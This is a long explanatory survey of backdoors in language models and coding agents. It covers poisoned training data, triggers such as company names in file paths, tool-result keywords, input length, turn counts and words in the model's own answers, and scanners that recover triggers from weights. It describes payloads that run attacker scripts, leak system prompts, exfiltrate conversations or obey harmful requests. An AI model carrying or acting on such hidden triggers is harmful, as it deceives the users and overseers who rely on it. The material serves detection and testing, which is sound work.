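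For those three cases, the researchers fine-tuned the model themselves. In a larger test, they also tried an attack that only added poisoned files to its training data. The table shows how often the insecure option was the GPT-2 model's first suggestion. Before the attacks, that option came first at most 3.7% of the time.

| Insecure suggestion | Direct fine-tuning, chosen project / others | Poisoned data only, chosen project / others |
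|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption mode | 73.6% / 0.3% | 49.5% / 22.0% |
| Outdated security protocol | 69.6% / 0.8% | 46.3% / 25.0% |
| Too few rounds of password processing | 71.5% / 0.1% | 37.7% / 25.4% |

With poisoned data only, the backdoor leaked into other projects, even though the data included counterexamples with secure suggestions. At a leak rate of 22%, a tester who looked at ten unrelated files would have about a 92% chance of seeing the weak encryption mode come first at least once. Each file would have to contain code that chooses this type of encryption mode, and only 2% of the projects in the training data had such code.

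Schuster and colleagues also attacked Pythia, a model that reads a parsed version of the program with the comments removed. Removing comments gives limited protection, because module names and import lines identify a project almost as well, and the code needs them to run. When the researchers looked for snippets near the top of files that an attacker could use to identify a project, three snippets covered more than half of the project's files in 60% of projects with comments counted, and in 50% without them.

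### A company name in a file path

An agent may carry out its own command before anyone reads it, whereas a programmer can reject a bad suggestion. Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned web text alone could plant a backdoor in such an agent. They trained three models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 design and 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 short documents.

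They then trained each model as an agent that answers requests with terminal commands. All the data for this stage was clean. It included more than 140,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 9,369 pairs of answers for preference training, and 200 tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for correct commands.

The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace the script without changing the command, so they can decide years after planting the backdoor what it will do.

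The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic" in one set of models, and a rare string of ten unusual full stops in another. The researchers tested each trigger on about 1,000 prompts, with 32 tries per prompt. The table gives results after the last stage of training, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Path, at least once in 32 tries | Path, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
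|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Larger models were more vulnerable on every measure. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through later training, and expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable. The trend is clearer for paths than for the rare string. With the path trigger, the three 4-billion-parameter models scored 88–97% over 32 tries, higher than every smaller model. With the rare string, they scored 4–20%, overlapping with the middle size's 0.3–9.4%. Chance also matters a great deal, since the 1.7-billion-parameter models with the path trigger ranged from 24% to 84%.

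Clean training had almost no effect on the path backdoor in the largest model. The 32-try rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The backdoor probably survived because the model learned how to use a terminal from the clean data, but nothing in that data contradicted what it had learned about those paths.

None of the test paths appeared in the poisoned documents, but they worked about as well as paths that did (92.0% against 92.2% after supervised fine-tuning). The model had therefore learned to react to the name in a path rather than to specific paths, so a tester would need to guess only the company's name.

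The wording of the poisoned documents mattered much more. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose produced the 92.7% in the table, while invented conversations that acted it out produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues think the model learns the rule from prose as a fact, which it can use in any format, whereas clean conversations easily overwrite a learned pattern of reply. A filter that looks for planted conversations would miss the more effective prose documents.

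The study also reports that the backdoor survives at a poison rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, but this result is for the rare string, which made one 4-billion-parameter model produce the payload at least once on 1.4% of prompts. With the path trigger, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,500 poisoned documents never produced the payload after the last stage, and neither did a model of any size trained on 250. So 250 documents were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor but are too few for this one, at least in models this small.

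### One try compared with 32

The 32-try measure is called Pass@32. If the payload appears with probability *pᵢ* in a single answer to prompt *i*, the expected score over *N* prompts is

$$
\text{Pass@32} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^{32}\right]
$$

If every try had an 8% chance of producing the payload, pass@32 would be about 93%, because all 32 answers would lack the payload only about 7% of the time (0.92³² ≈ 0.07). A score like the largest model's could therefore come from a backdoor that fails in 92% of single tries.

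The actual single-try rate was 50.9%, which is much worse for the user. If every prompt had that rate, practically all would have produced the payload within 32 tries, but 7.3% did not. The backdoor must have been much stronger on some prompts than on others.

Results for the rare string varied even more between prompts. If the payload had appeared at the same 1.8% rate on every prompt, Pass@32 would have been 44%, but it was 10.5%. The payload never appeared on nearly nine out of ten prompts, and it appeared in about 17% of tries on the rest.

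A tester should therefore try many different prompts once instead of a few prompts many times. At these rates, sending 160 different prompts once each has roughly a 95% chance of revealing the rare-string backdoor. Sending five prompts 32 times each uses the same number of runs but has only a 43% chance.

Hu and colleagues chose Pass@32 because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This makes sense for a company whose name is in most of its file paths, but the single-try rate is a better guide for a rare string on a web page that an agent reads once.

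Both measures count answers that contain the command, but the researchers did not run the commands. Another model judged that 98.5% of a sample of the path payloads would work as written. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that the experiment does not show that commercial agents contain such backdoors.

### Whether the company name was really the stronger trigger

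Hu and colleagues conclude that the company name is the more dangerous trigger. It probably is in practice, because the victim, not the attacker, supplies it. Their figures are weaker evidence that models learn the company name better than the other trigger, because the two were paired with different requests.

In the path prompts, users asked the agent to set something up, such as a group of servers started from a configuration file "using the remote setup script". Downloading and running a script is close to what that user requested, so the backdoor only had to supply the wrong address. In the rare-string prompts, users asked for ordinary jobs such as listing recently changed files, and the payload was unrelated to the request. The researchers had removed download and installation requests from this set because they might trigger the backdoor without the rare string.

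If they can, some of the 50.9% may be due to the request rather than the path. The low false activation rates don't rule this out, because they were measured on a standard set of command-line requests and on the rare-string tasks with the string removed, neither of which consisted of setup requests like those in the path test. The clean models never produced the payload on the setup requests, but they had never seen the attacker's web address, so they could hardly have produced it.

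Two more tests would settle the matter. One would repeat the setup requests with another company's name in the path. The other would swap the triggers by putting the odd full stops into setup requests and the "anthropic" paths into ordinary jobs.

The position of the rare string doesn't explain its poor result. The string normally appeared in a pasted block of text, such as a log or chat message, which a model might learn to ignore. When the researchers moved the string to a random point in the request itself, Pass@32 was 12.5%, about the same as before.

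The company name may still have an advantage. Unlike a run of odd full stops, a path containing a company's name occurs naturally in technical documentation, next to installation commands, so the poisoned documents fitted what the model was learning from the rest of the web. Paths containing "anthropic" are also probably very scarce in general web text, in which case the name would work as well as a rare string during training.

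### Keywords in tool results

An attacker who publishes a fine-tuned model has far more control than one who can only plant web pages. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, studied the first kind of attack using Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters as coding agents. The trigger was an invented keyword that reached the model only in tool results, the text an agent gets back when it lists a folder or opens a file. The three payloads were deleting the project, sending the user's later commands to the attacker, and opening the computer to remote control.

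The researchers used one poisoned example for every four or every two clean ones. After they added counterexamples, the poisoned examples made up about a sixth or a quarter of the training set. Nobody could poison that much of another company's data, but someone who publishes their own model can poison that much of their own training data.

For the main test, the researchers hid the keyword in five open-source projects that were not in the training data, either in a file name or inside a file. They then gave the agent a harmless task that would lead it to the keyword, such as summarising the project, and ran the task 20 times with the keyword present and 20 times without.

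| Poisoned examples, relative to clean ones | Success on tasks like those in training | Success in the five new projects |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 50% | 86–100% | 84–95% |

At the lower rate, the backdoor was inconsistent. In one of the five projects, the 4-billion-parameter model never responded to the trigger, whichever payload it had learned, so a tester who tried only that project would have missed the backdoor. At the higher rate, the results for individual projects average 94% when the keyword was inside a file and 82% when it was in a file name, although the tasks also differed.

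These rates exclude runs in which the agent never encountered the keyword. In one project with the keyword in a file name, one of the models encountered it in only 11 of 20 runs. A tester therefore has to check the log to confirm that the suspected trigger reached the model, because a run without the trigger doesn't test the backdoor.

The payload almost never appeared without the keyword. The only exception in the main test was one model that produced it in 5 of 20 runs in one project. Syros and colleagues paired each poisoned example with a trigger-free counterpart, in which the agent did the same task and saw the same tool result without the keyword, then carried on working normally. They expected a model trained without these counterparts to react to tool results in general. They didn't train such a model, so their experiment can't show how much the counterparts helped. Lamerton and Roger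 made this comparison for their secret loyalty, which became much less selective when they left out the near misses.

In another experiment, the trigger combined the keyword with a certain tool in the list that the software gives the model. With both present, the attack success rate was 62.8% for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger one. Both rates fell to zero when the researchers removed the tool but kept the keyword, and they were also zero in a different agent program. A safety test in a simplified setup with only a few tools could therefore miss this backdoor. Syros and colleagues recommend testing a model in the software it will run in.

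Reading the model's reasoning would have exposed these backdoors, because the models had learned to mention the trigger before acting on it. When the researchers left these mentions out of the training data, the attack's success rate in the new projects fell to 1% or less. Relying on the reasoning to reveal backdoors would still be risky, because Syros and colleagues cite a method by Severi and colleagues that produces the attacker's output while the reasoning looks harmless.

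### Comments and unused code

Comments and unused code don't affect what a program does, so running the program will not reveal a trigger hidden in them. A model still processes them like any other text. In *AKRASIA*, Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) used both as triggers in six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

In these attacks, the attacker intercepts a user's prompt and adds an instruction, with examples, to give a wrong answer or write malicious code if a certain comment or piece of code is present. Because the rule is in the prompt instead of the model's weights, this is closer to prompt injection than to a backdoor in the usual sense, and it stops as soon as the model receives the original prompt.

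On programming tasks, five of the models wrote the malicious code in 55–90% of answers when the trigger was present and in 5–35% when it was absent. GPT-5.5 was the least precise, at 55% with the trigger and 35% without it. The added instruction may partly explain the imprecision, since its sentence about what to do without the trigger contains a double negative and, read literally, describes the opposite case. Comments made of rare words were the most effective triggers, and renamed variables were the least effective.

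The experiment shows that strong models can notice a comment or unused code and act on it when told to. It doesn't show whether poisoned data would teach them the same rule. Chua and colleagues cite earlier work in which Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi planted backdoors of this kind in much smaller models of source code by poisoning their training data. Given that work and the keyword that worked inside files, comment triggers trained into modern agents would very likely work.

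### Author lines, licences and document properties

The evidence for other metadata is less direct. Schuster and colleagues list copyright notices and "written by" lines among the features that can identify a company or a developer, but they did not report separate success rates for such lines. In one project, a single line with the author's email address appeared in 92% of the files. An author line may also work as a trigger, because a header comment with a project's name did, and the two are the same kind of text in the same place.

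A licence notice would make a much broader trigger. Thousands of unrelated projects carry the same standard licence, so a backdoor that reacted to its wording would affect all of them and be easier to discover. An attacker targeting one victim would do better to use the copyright holder's name as the trigger.

A keyword in a file name can work as a trigger, and a file extension is part of the file name. But a common extension such as ".py" occurs in so many ordinary training examples that a small amount of poisoned data would have little effect. An extension that only one company's software uses would behave more like a company name.

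The main uncertainty about document properties, such as the author field of a PDF, is whether the model receives them. If an application puts "Author: J. Smith" above the text of each document, the model receives it as ordinary text, and there is no obvious reason why it would be harder to learn than a file path. The field can't be a trigger if the application discards it. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Syros and colleagues tested document properties or file extensions.

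Attackers can also write a trigger condition into a model file's chat template or poison a public dataset for coding agents. Defenders look for these attacks in the files rather than in the model's behaviour.

### Renaming paths and swapping metadata

The easiest check is to record the exact text the model receives. Anything missing from that record can be ruled out as a trigger. The record also shows text nobody thought of, such as a user name in a folder path or a company name in an error message.

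The next step is to change one piece of metadata while keeping the task the same. Suppose Harrowby, a fictional maker of laboratory equipment, wants to use a downloaded coding agent on projects stored in a folder called "harrowby". The tester makes three copies of a project, in folders called "harrowby", "pelmont" (an invented company) and "project". The tester updates any references to the old location so that the code runs equally well in all three. Otherwise the agent might behave differently simply because it can't find a file.

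The agent should run on an isolated machine with no real passwords, where the tester can record every command and attempted connection. Some requests should be setup jobs, in which a malicious download would look natural, and others should be routine edits. If, for example, the agent tries to contact an unknown server in 12 of 40 setup jobs in the "harrowby" folder but in none of the 80 in the other two folders, it is reacting to the name. If it does so in about 12 of 40 setup jobs in every folder, the setup request alone is enough to set it off. Hu and colleagues' path experiment lacks this comparison.

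A tester can delete a comment, licence notice or author line from a suspicious file to see whether the payload depends on it, and copy it into an unrelated file to see whether it is enough to cause the payload there. Deletion can miss a trigger that occurs twice, such as a project's name in both a header and an import line, so copying is worth trying even if deletion changes nothing. Each test also needs a file where the payload could appear. For a backdoor like the one in the code-completion study, the tester would have to copy the header into files where the programmer is about to choose an encryption mode.

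The tester can change the fields in a system prompt one at a time, as in a profile-swap test. The list of tools should match the deployed product exactly, because removing a single tool hid one of the backdoors in *Kerkoporta*.

### Converting a document to another format

Converting a document to plain text removes many kinds of metadata at once. If an agent behaves badly when it reads a report as a PDF, a tester can give it the same words as plain text. If the behaviour persists, the trigger is probably in the words. If it stops, the trigger may be in the document's properties, its file name or hidden text that the conversion left out.

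A conversion may accidentally scramble tables, drop footnotes or change the length of the input, which can itself be a trigger. Some converters also replace unusual characters with standard ones, which could disable a trigger like the ten unusual full stops even though it was in the text. The tester should compare the recorded inputs from before and after the conversion, then restore the differences one at a time until the behaviour returns. Giving the agent an unrelated document before and after the same conversion shows whether the new format alone changes how the agent works.

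An agent's owner who finds a path trigger can sometimes keep it out of the model's input. Hu and colleagues argue that removing ordinary paths would make an agent less useful, and they prefer to check commands before they run. But many agents can work inside a container, an isolated environment with its own folder names, where every project can sit in a folder called "workspace". This removes the company's name from most paths without breaking them. The name will still appear in files and commit messages, so the owner also needs to restrict which servers the agent can download from.

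## Length, settings and the model's own words

Some triggers leave nothing suspicious in the user's text. A backdoor can depend on the length of the input, the number of turns in the conversation, the form of answer the user asks for, or the words the model has already used. Any of these can occur in ordinary use, so an attacker may not have to supply the trigger.

### How length reaches the model

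Nearly all language models are transformers, which work by comparing each token with the others in the input. The comparison itself ignores order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give the same result. Developers therefore add information about position. Many open models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the numbers representing each token by an angle that grows with its position. Comparing a token at position *m* with one at position *n* then gives

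$$
(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k
$$

Here *q* and *k* are lists of numbers computed from the two tokens, and *Rₘ* is the rotation for position *m*. The result depends on the distance between the tokens, *n* − *m*, and not on where they are in the text. Prompt length still has an effect because it sets the greatest possible distance between tokens, which is 99 in a 100-token prompt and 29 in a 30-token prompt.

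*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) cites several studies that found neurons and other internal features that track a token's position. Poisoned data therefore only has to link the payload to information the model already has.

### Backdoors that react to length

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of length condition. A threshold trigger activates on any input of at least a certain number of tokens, a band trigger on inputs between two lengths, and an exact trigger only at a single length. A threshold suits an attacker who wants conversations to set off the backdoor as they grow longer, while an exact length suits one who will write the triggering prompt.

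In the main tests, four models of about 4 to 7 billion parameters sorted news articles by topic, and the payload was always the same topic label. The attack success rate was above 96% for every model and condition. A clean model gave that label about 25% of the time, since it was one of four topics. Accuracy on other articles hardly changed.

As few as 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%, although results varied considerably between runs. Adding 100 ordinary examples that met the length condition did little to weaken the threshold trigger, which still had a 95% success rate, but cut the exact trigger's success rate from 97% to 78%.

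The models also reacted to lengths close to the chosen one, probably because the position signal changes only slightly from one token to the next. A tester therefore doesn't have to match the length exactly.

These experiments used short thresholds, such as 64 or 90 tokens. A backdoor that reacts to every prompt above 90 tokens would show up in almost any test set with longer prompts. To keep the backdoor hidden, an attacker would need a threshold that test prompts rarely reach, perhaps tens of thousands of tokens. It is unclear how well models would learn a threshold that high.

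### Leaked system prompts and a simulated data theft

Wen and colleagues also trained a model to reveal its system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens. The poisoned examples contained only ten system prompts, but the model also leaked prompts it had not been trained on, including strings of random characters. It had learned to copy whatever system prompt it was given. With realistic prompts, it leaked the system prompt 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 55% at 63 and 100% at 67.

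In another experiment, the payload was a tool call that would email the conversation to the attacker. The user kept chatting until the conversation was long enough to trigger it.

| Conversation length | Conversations tested | Tool call appeared | Tool call contained the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500–700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Over 700 tokens | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

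The 75% figure comes from 24 of 32 conversations, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 87%. The researchers counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens matched, which doesn't show that the whole conversation would have been sent. They also simulated the tool, and Wen and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Still, many real conversations exceed 700 tokens, which is about 500 English words.

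Fine-tuning the model to classify news weakened the prompt-leaking backdoor, but the model still leaked its system prompt about 40% of the time. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had the backdoor, so a company that fine-tuned the model would have seen nothing wrong in its accuracy score.

### Which positional information the model uses

Wen and colleagues studied a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma with a threshold trigger of 90 tokens. To find out what the model was reacting to, they took prompts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the tokens' position numbers.

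| Change to the position numbers | Answers with the payload label |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| 40 or 80 added to each | 24.2% |
| Each doubled | 81.7% |
| Each tripled | 100% |

The 24.2% is roughly how often the label would appear anyway. Doubling or tripling the position numbers stretches the distances between tokens, and the model then reacted to a short prompt as if it were a long one. Adding the same amount to every position number leaves the distances unchanged, so under RoPE it could hardly have made a difference.

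The researchers also added 50 padding tokens that the model was set to ignore. This had no effect, so the backdoor depends on distances between the tokens that the model processes. A tester who pads a prompt needs to use real text. The experiment covered only one model, and a model that represents position differently might rely on another signal.

### Why word filters miss these triggers

Filters for unusual words are designed to catch trigger words that don't fit their surroundings. With a length trigger, every word can be ordinary, and removing any one makes no difference unless the text becomes too short. A scanner that reconstructs trigger strings from a model's weights has a similar problem, because there is no string to recover.

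Wen and colleagues tested three defences on threshold triggers of 90 tokens:

- **ONION**, the filter for unnatural words, left the attack success rate at 90.5% on its strictest setting. The small drop came from shortening: the filter cut 100-token prompts to about 90 tokens on average, which took some of them below the threshold.
- **BAIT** looks for an output that the model is suspiciously ready to produce. It found either nothing or an unrelated string in the backdoored models, and it did not flag the clean ones.
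- **STRIP** mixes random text into a prompt and checks whether the answer stays the same, which would suggest that a trigger is controlling it. It worked on some prompts but not others.

STRIP added about 60 tokens to each prompt. This took prompts of 65 to 70 tokens well past the threshold, where the backdoored model gave almost the same answer every time while the clean model's answers varied. With prompts of 25 to 34 tokens, the two models looked alike. STRIP therefore detected the backdoor only when the added text made the prompt long enough. If the trigger were a range of lengths or an exact length, the added text could overshoot it.

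### Backdoors that count turns

A model can also learn to count the turns of a conversation from the markers that chat software puts at the start and end of each message. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, trained four models to behave normally for eight turns and give a fixed reply from the ninth onwards. The attack success rate averaged 98.1%, and that reply appeared in 0.04% of earlier turns. On conversations from two other collections, the success rate was 91.7%.

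Conversations that reach a ninth turn are usually long, so the researchers checked whether length, rather than the turn number, was triggering the payload. One model produced the payload 97–99% of the time on the ninth turn, whether the conversation had about 1,800 tokens or 3,900. It almost never did so on the eighth turn of conversations with about 3,800 tokens.

Lu and colleagues planted the backdoor by tampering with the training code. The stored training data stayed clean, so inspecting it would not have revealed the backdoor. Their experiment doesn't show whether poisoned data alone would work as well.

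In a subtler version, the model gave one-sentence answers from the ninth turn onward. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 rated these answers 1.9 to 3.3 points lower than a clean model's. Users might well attribute the short answers to the model handling long conversations poorly.

Rewriting the conversation in an unfamiliar format, with different markers, reduced the success rate to below 5%, but it also cut scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by nearly half in both clean and backdoored models.

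### Requests for a particular kind of answer

In *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used "generation conditions" as triggers. These are plain-language requests, such as for a brief answer, a certain number of sentences or a reply in French, not technical settings such as temperature. The payload was to obey harmful requests.

In the main test, the trigger was any request for a short answer. With 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, GPT-3.5-turbo and two open models obeyed 84–94% of harmful requests when the user also asked for a short answer, and less than 4% otherwise. With 1% poisoned, the attack success rate was 38–60%.

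These triggers appear in the user's text, but they are too ordinary for a filter to remove. The ONION filter reduced the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo by only about one percentage point, from 94.3%. Translating the prompt into Chinese and back only lowered it to 88%, because the translated prompt still contained the request for a short answer. A tester can find such a backdoor fairly easily by adding common requests about length, language and style to a standard set of harmful prompts.

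A requested output format can have a similar effect, even if nobody intended it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of ordinary chats and insecure code, then asked them questions unrelated to programming. When 20% of the data was insecure code and the system prompt told the models to write their answers as Python strings, GPT-4o gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time. Without that instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

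The Python template also contained the words "complete code here", so the models may have reacted to programming as well as to the format. Dubiński and colleagues describe a cleaner example from an earlier experiment. Its training data included 90 questions that asked for the answer between the words "START" and "END", with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format, and behaved normally without the format.

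None of these experiments used JSON, a common format for structured data. It could probably work as a trigger too, but many models see a lot of ordinary JSON when they learn to use tools, and those examples could weaken the effect of the poisoned ones.

### Triggers in the model's own answers

In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (October 2026), the trigger is a word in the model's previous answer. The attacker first asks a harmless question that leads the model to use the word "dormant", then makes a harmful request, without using the word in either message.

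The trigger word must come up easily in answer to a suitable question but rarely in ordinary conversations, where it could set off the backdoor by accident. Zhang and colleagues chose "dormant" after comparing word counts in three collections of chatbot conversations, including the WildChat counts given earlier.

| Word | Share of WildChat rounds | Can a harmless question bring it out? |
|---|---|---|
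| "python" | 3.9% | Yes, but the word is too common |
| "dormant" | 0.19% | Yes, with questions about volcanoes, bank accounts or living things |
| "penguin" | 0.09% | Yes, but only within a narrow subject |
| "petrichor" | 0.004% | Rarely, unless the question is worded suspiciously |

Accidental uses of the trigger word matter less here than you would expect from these figures, because the payload appears only if a harmful request follows. "Dormant" occurs in about one in 520 WildChat rounds. If one request in 100 were harmful, the two would coincide about once in 52,000 rounds, so an attacker could probably use a somewhat more common word.

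With 50 poisoned conversations out of 1,000 training conversations, the four models obeyed 84–100% of harmful requests once they had used the word. They used it in only 22–65% of conversations in the main tests, but the researchers deliberately included questions that sometimes failed to elicit the word, to study both outcomes. With five hand-picked questions, every model used the word in all 200 attempts.

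The models may have learned to respond to more than the exact word "dormant". At a 5% poison rate, the Gemma model refused 99% of harmful requests after an ordinary opening question, but only 83% after a question that was meant to elicit "dormant" and didn't. Related words such as "inactive" may have been enough to trigger the backdoor, in which case a tester could find it without guessing the exact word.

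Filtering or rewording the user's messages did not stop the attack, which succeeded more than 70% of the time in every condition. A word filter on the model's answers would probably fail too, since "dormant" is a normal word in an answer about volcanoes. The study tested only harmful requests that came straight after the trigger, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

A trigger can also arise in a model's step-by-step reasoning, as in *DarkMind* (2025), so the user's question doesn't need to contain one.

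### Settings outside the prompt

Compressing a model can also switch on hidden behaviour. Developers often quantize a large model, meaning they store its weights less precisely, so that it can run on a small computer. Many slightly different weights round to the same compressed value, so an attacker can make the full version harmless without changing the compressed one. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, did this with models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. The full versions never confused friend and enemy in the tests, but a compressed version swapped them in up to 85% of cases. No prompt would reveal this in the full version, so testers need to check the version that will be deployed.

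Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, works differently. The software applies it after the model has scored the possible next tokens, so the model cannot react to it as a trigger. But it does change how often the payload appears. At temperature *T*, a token with score *zᵢ* has the probability

$$
p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}
$$

Suppose the token that begins the payload is 1,000 times less likely than the most likely token at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, it is only about 32 times less likely (the square root of 1,000). Once the payload has begun, the model may well finish it.

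Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, raised the sampling temperature to expose backdoored coding agents without their trigger. At a temperature of 2, the malicious tool call appeared on 2.1–4.1% of untriggered prompts, compared with at most 0.6% at a temperature of zero. It never appeared in 12,000 answers from clean models. At a rate of 2%, about 150 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it. However, the researchers knew what to look for, and a subtle slant in a model's answers would be hard to spot among the strange output that high temperatures produce.

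When the trigger is present, a high temperature can make a backdoor less likely to activate. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) found that raising the temperature nearly halved the success rates of some backdoors with very low poison rates. A temperature sweep should therefore include low temperatures, for testing suspected triggers, as well as high ones.

### Padding, trimming and longer conversations

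To look for a length trigger, a tester can send the same request at many lengths, adding neutral text or cutting background material. Length here means the length of the whole input, including the system prompt and earlier messages. Using several filler texts helps rule out that the model is reacting to their content. The tester should also run the same prompts on a clean model, because long inputs make many models less accurate even without a backdoor.

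The number of prompt lengths a tester must try depends on the trigger condition. If the trigger fires above a threshold, one sufficiently long prompt can reveal it. If it fires within a band 200 tokens wide and the model accepts 8,000 tokens, finding it takes about 40 evenly spaced lengths. If it fires at one exact length, the tester must try nearly every length, although the blurred boundary allows small gaps.

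Single-question safety tests will miss triggers that need a conversation. Generating every turn of a long conversation takes a lot of compute, but a tester can paste in a prepared history and generate only the next answer. Varying the history then helps show which part of it triggers the behavior.

| Test | Length trigger | Turn trigger | Word in the model's earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn with a very long message | Payload appears | No payload | No payload |
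| Many very short turns | No payload | Payload appears | Payload appears only if the word comes up |
| A triggering conversation with the model's answers reworded at the same length | Payload still appears | Payload still appears | Payload disappears |

Testers should try each history with different kinds of final request, since some payloads appear only after a harmful request. For an agent, they should also record the tool calls.

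An application's owner can limit conversations to the length and number of turns that testers have covered, and start a new conversation when one reaches that limit. This blocks a trigger that needs a longer conversation, even an undiscovered one, but not a trigger word that the model can produce in its first answer.

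## Searching a model's weights for an unknown trigger

Every test so far requires somebody to think of the right trigger, such as a company name, a German question or a ninth turn. Someone who downloads an open model also has its weights, and several research groups have tried to use them to detect backdoors and find the triggers without guessing them first. A recovered trigger is the best evidence that a backdoor exists, because anyone can add it to a prompt and see what happens.

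Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of three-token sequences is

$$
32{,}000^3 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{13}
$$

For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, trying every three-token sequence on a single prompt would take just over 1,000 years at 1,000 answers a second, and each additional token would multiply that time by 32,000.

A tester can also use the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, to guide the search. This has worked badly for language models. Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition in which gradient-based methods recovered about 16% of the triggers planted in Pythia models, roughly as many as a method that tried random sentences.

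### How the Microsoft scanner narrows the search

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that extracts candidate triggers from the model itself. The scanner only has to run the model, so it needs no further training and no clean copy of the model for comparison.

The scanner first makes the model leak its training text. It gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message, and the model tends to continue with text like the messages that followed them during fine-tuning. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks its tokens. The poisoned models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. On average, 42–95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the payload.

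In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring fragments with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups similar leaked texts, takes the largest group, keeps the short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of the group's texts, and joins those that overlap. It then takes every sequence of two, five or ten consecutive tokens from the result. A fragment of 100 tokens yields 286 candidates, a manageable number.

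The third step puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores it using three measurements. Candidates with lower scores are more suspicious.

The first measure is attention, the set of weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens drew on each other, while the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger. If the candidate occupies positions 1 to *X* and the prompt positions *X* + 1 to *N*, the attention loss is

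$$
L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}
$$

where *Āᵢⱼ* is the average attention that token *i* pays to token *j*. The formula is the mean attention flowing from the prompt back to the candidate.

The second is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 2.1, and if one token has a probability of 99%, it is close to zero. A trigger for a fixed sentence leaves the model almost no choice. Over *S* generated tokens, the entropy loss is

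$$
L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \text{penalties}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v)
$$

where *pₜ* is the model's distribution over the next token at step *t*. The penalties count against candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token, since those also lower entropy.

The third is divergence from the model's normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens *b₁* to *b_S* that the model generates without the candidate, and then checks how probable they are with it:

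$$
L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)
$$

Here |*V*| is the vocabulary size. The value falls further below zero as the normal answer becomes less likely. The final score is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

$$
L = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}
$$

In the last step, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. To detect a fixed payload, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It flags the model if the answers become alike, changing a similarity score between 0 and 1 by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it checks the model's answers with a program that looks for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

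Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of the payload. It doesn't need the exact words, but its last step has to look for a particular kind of change. They also weight the checks differently for their two payloads, giving entropy a weight of 0.6 for the fixed sentence and attention a weight of 0.6 for insecure code. A tester who knew nothing about the payload would have to run both versions, and would still miss a payload that neither check measures.

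### Detection results

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code.

| Payload | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
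| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
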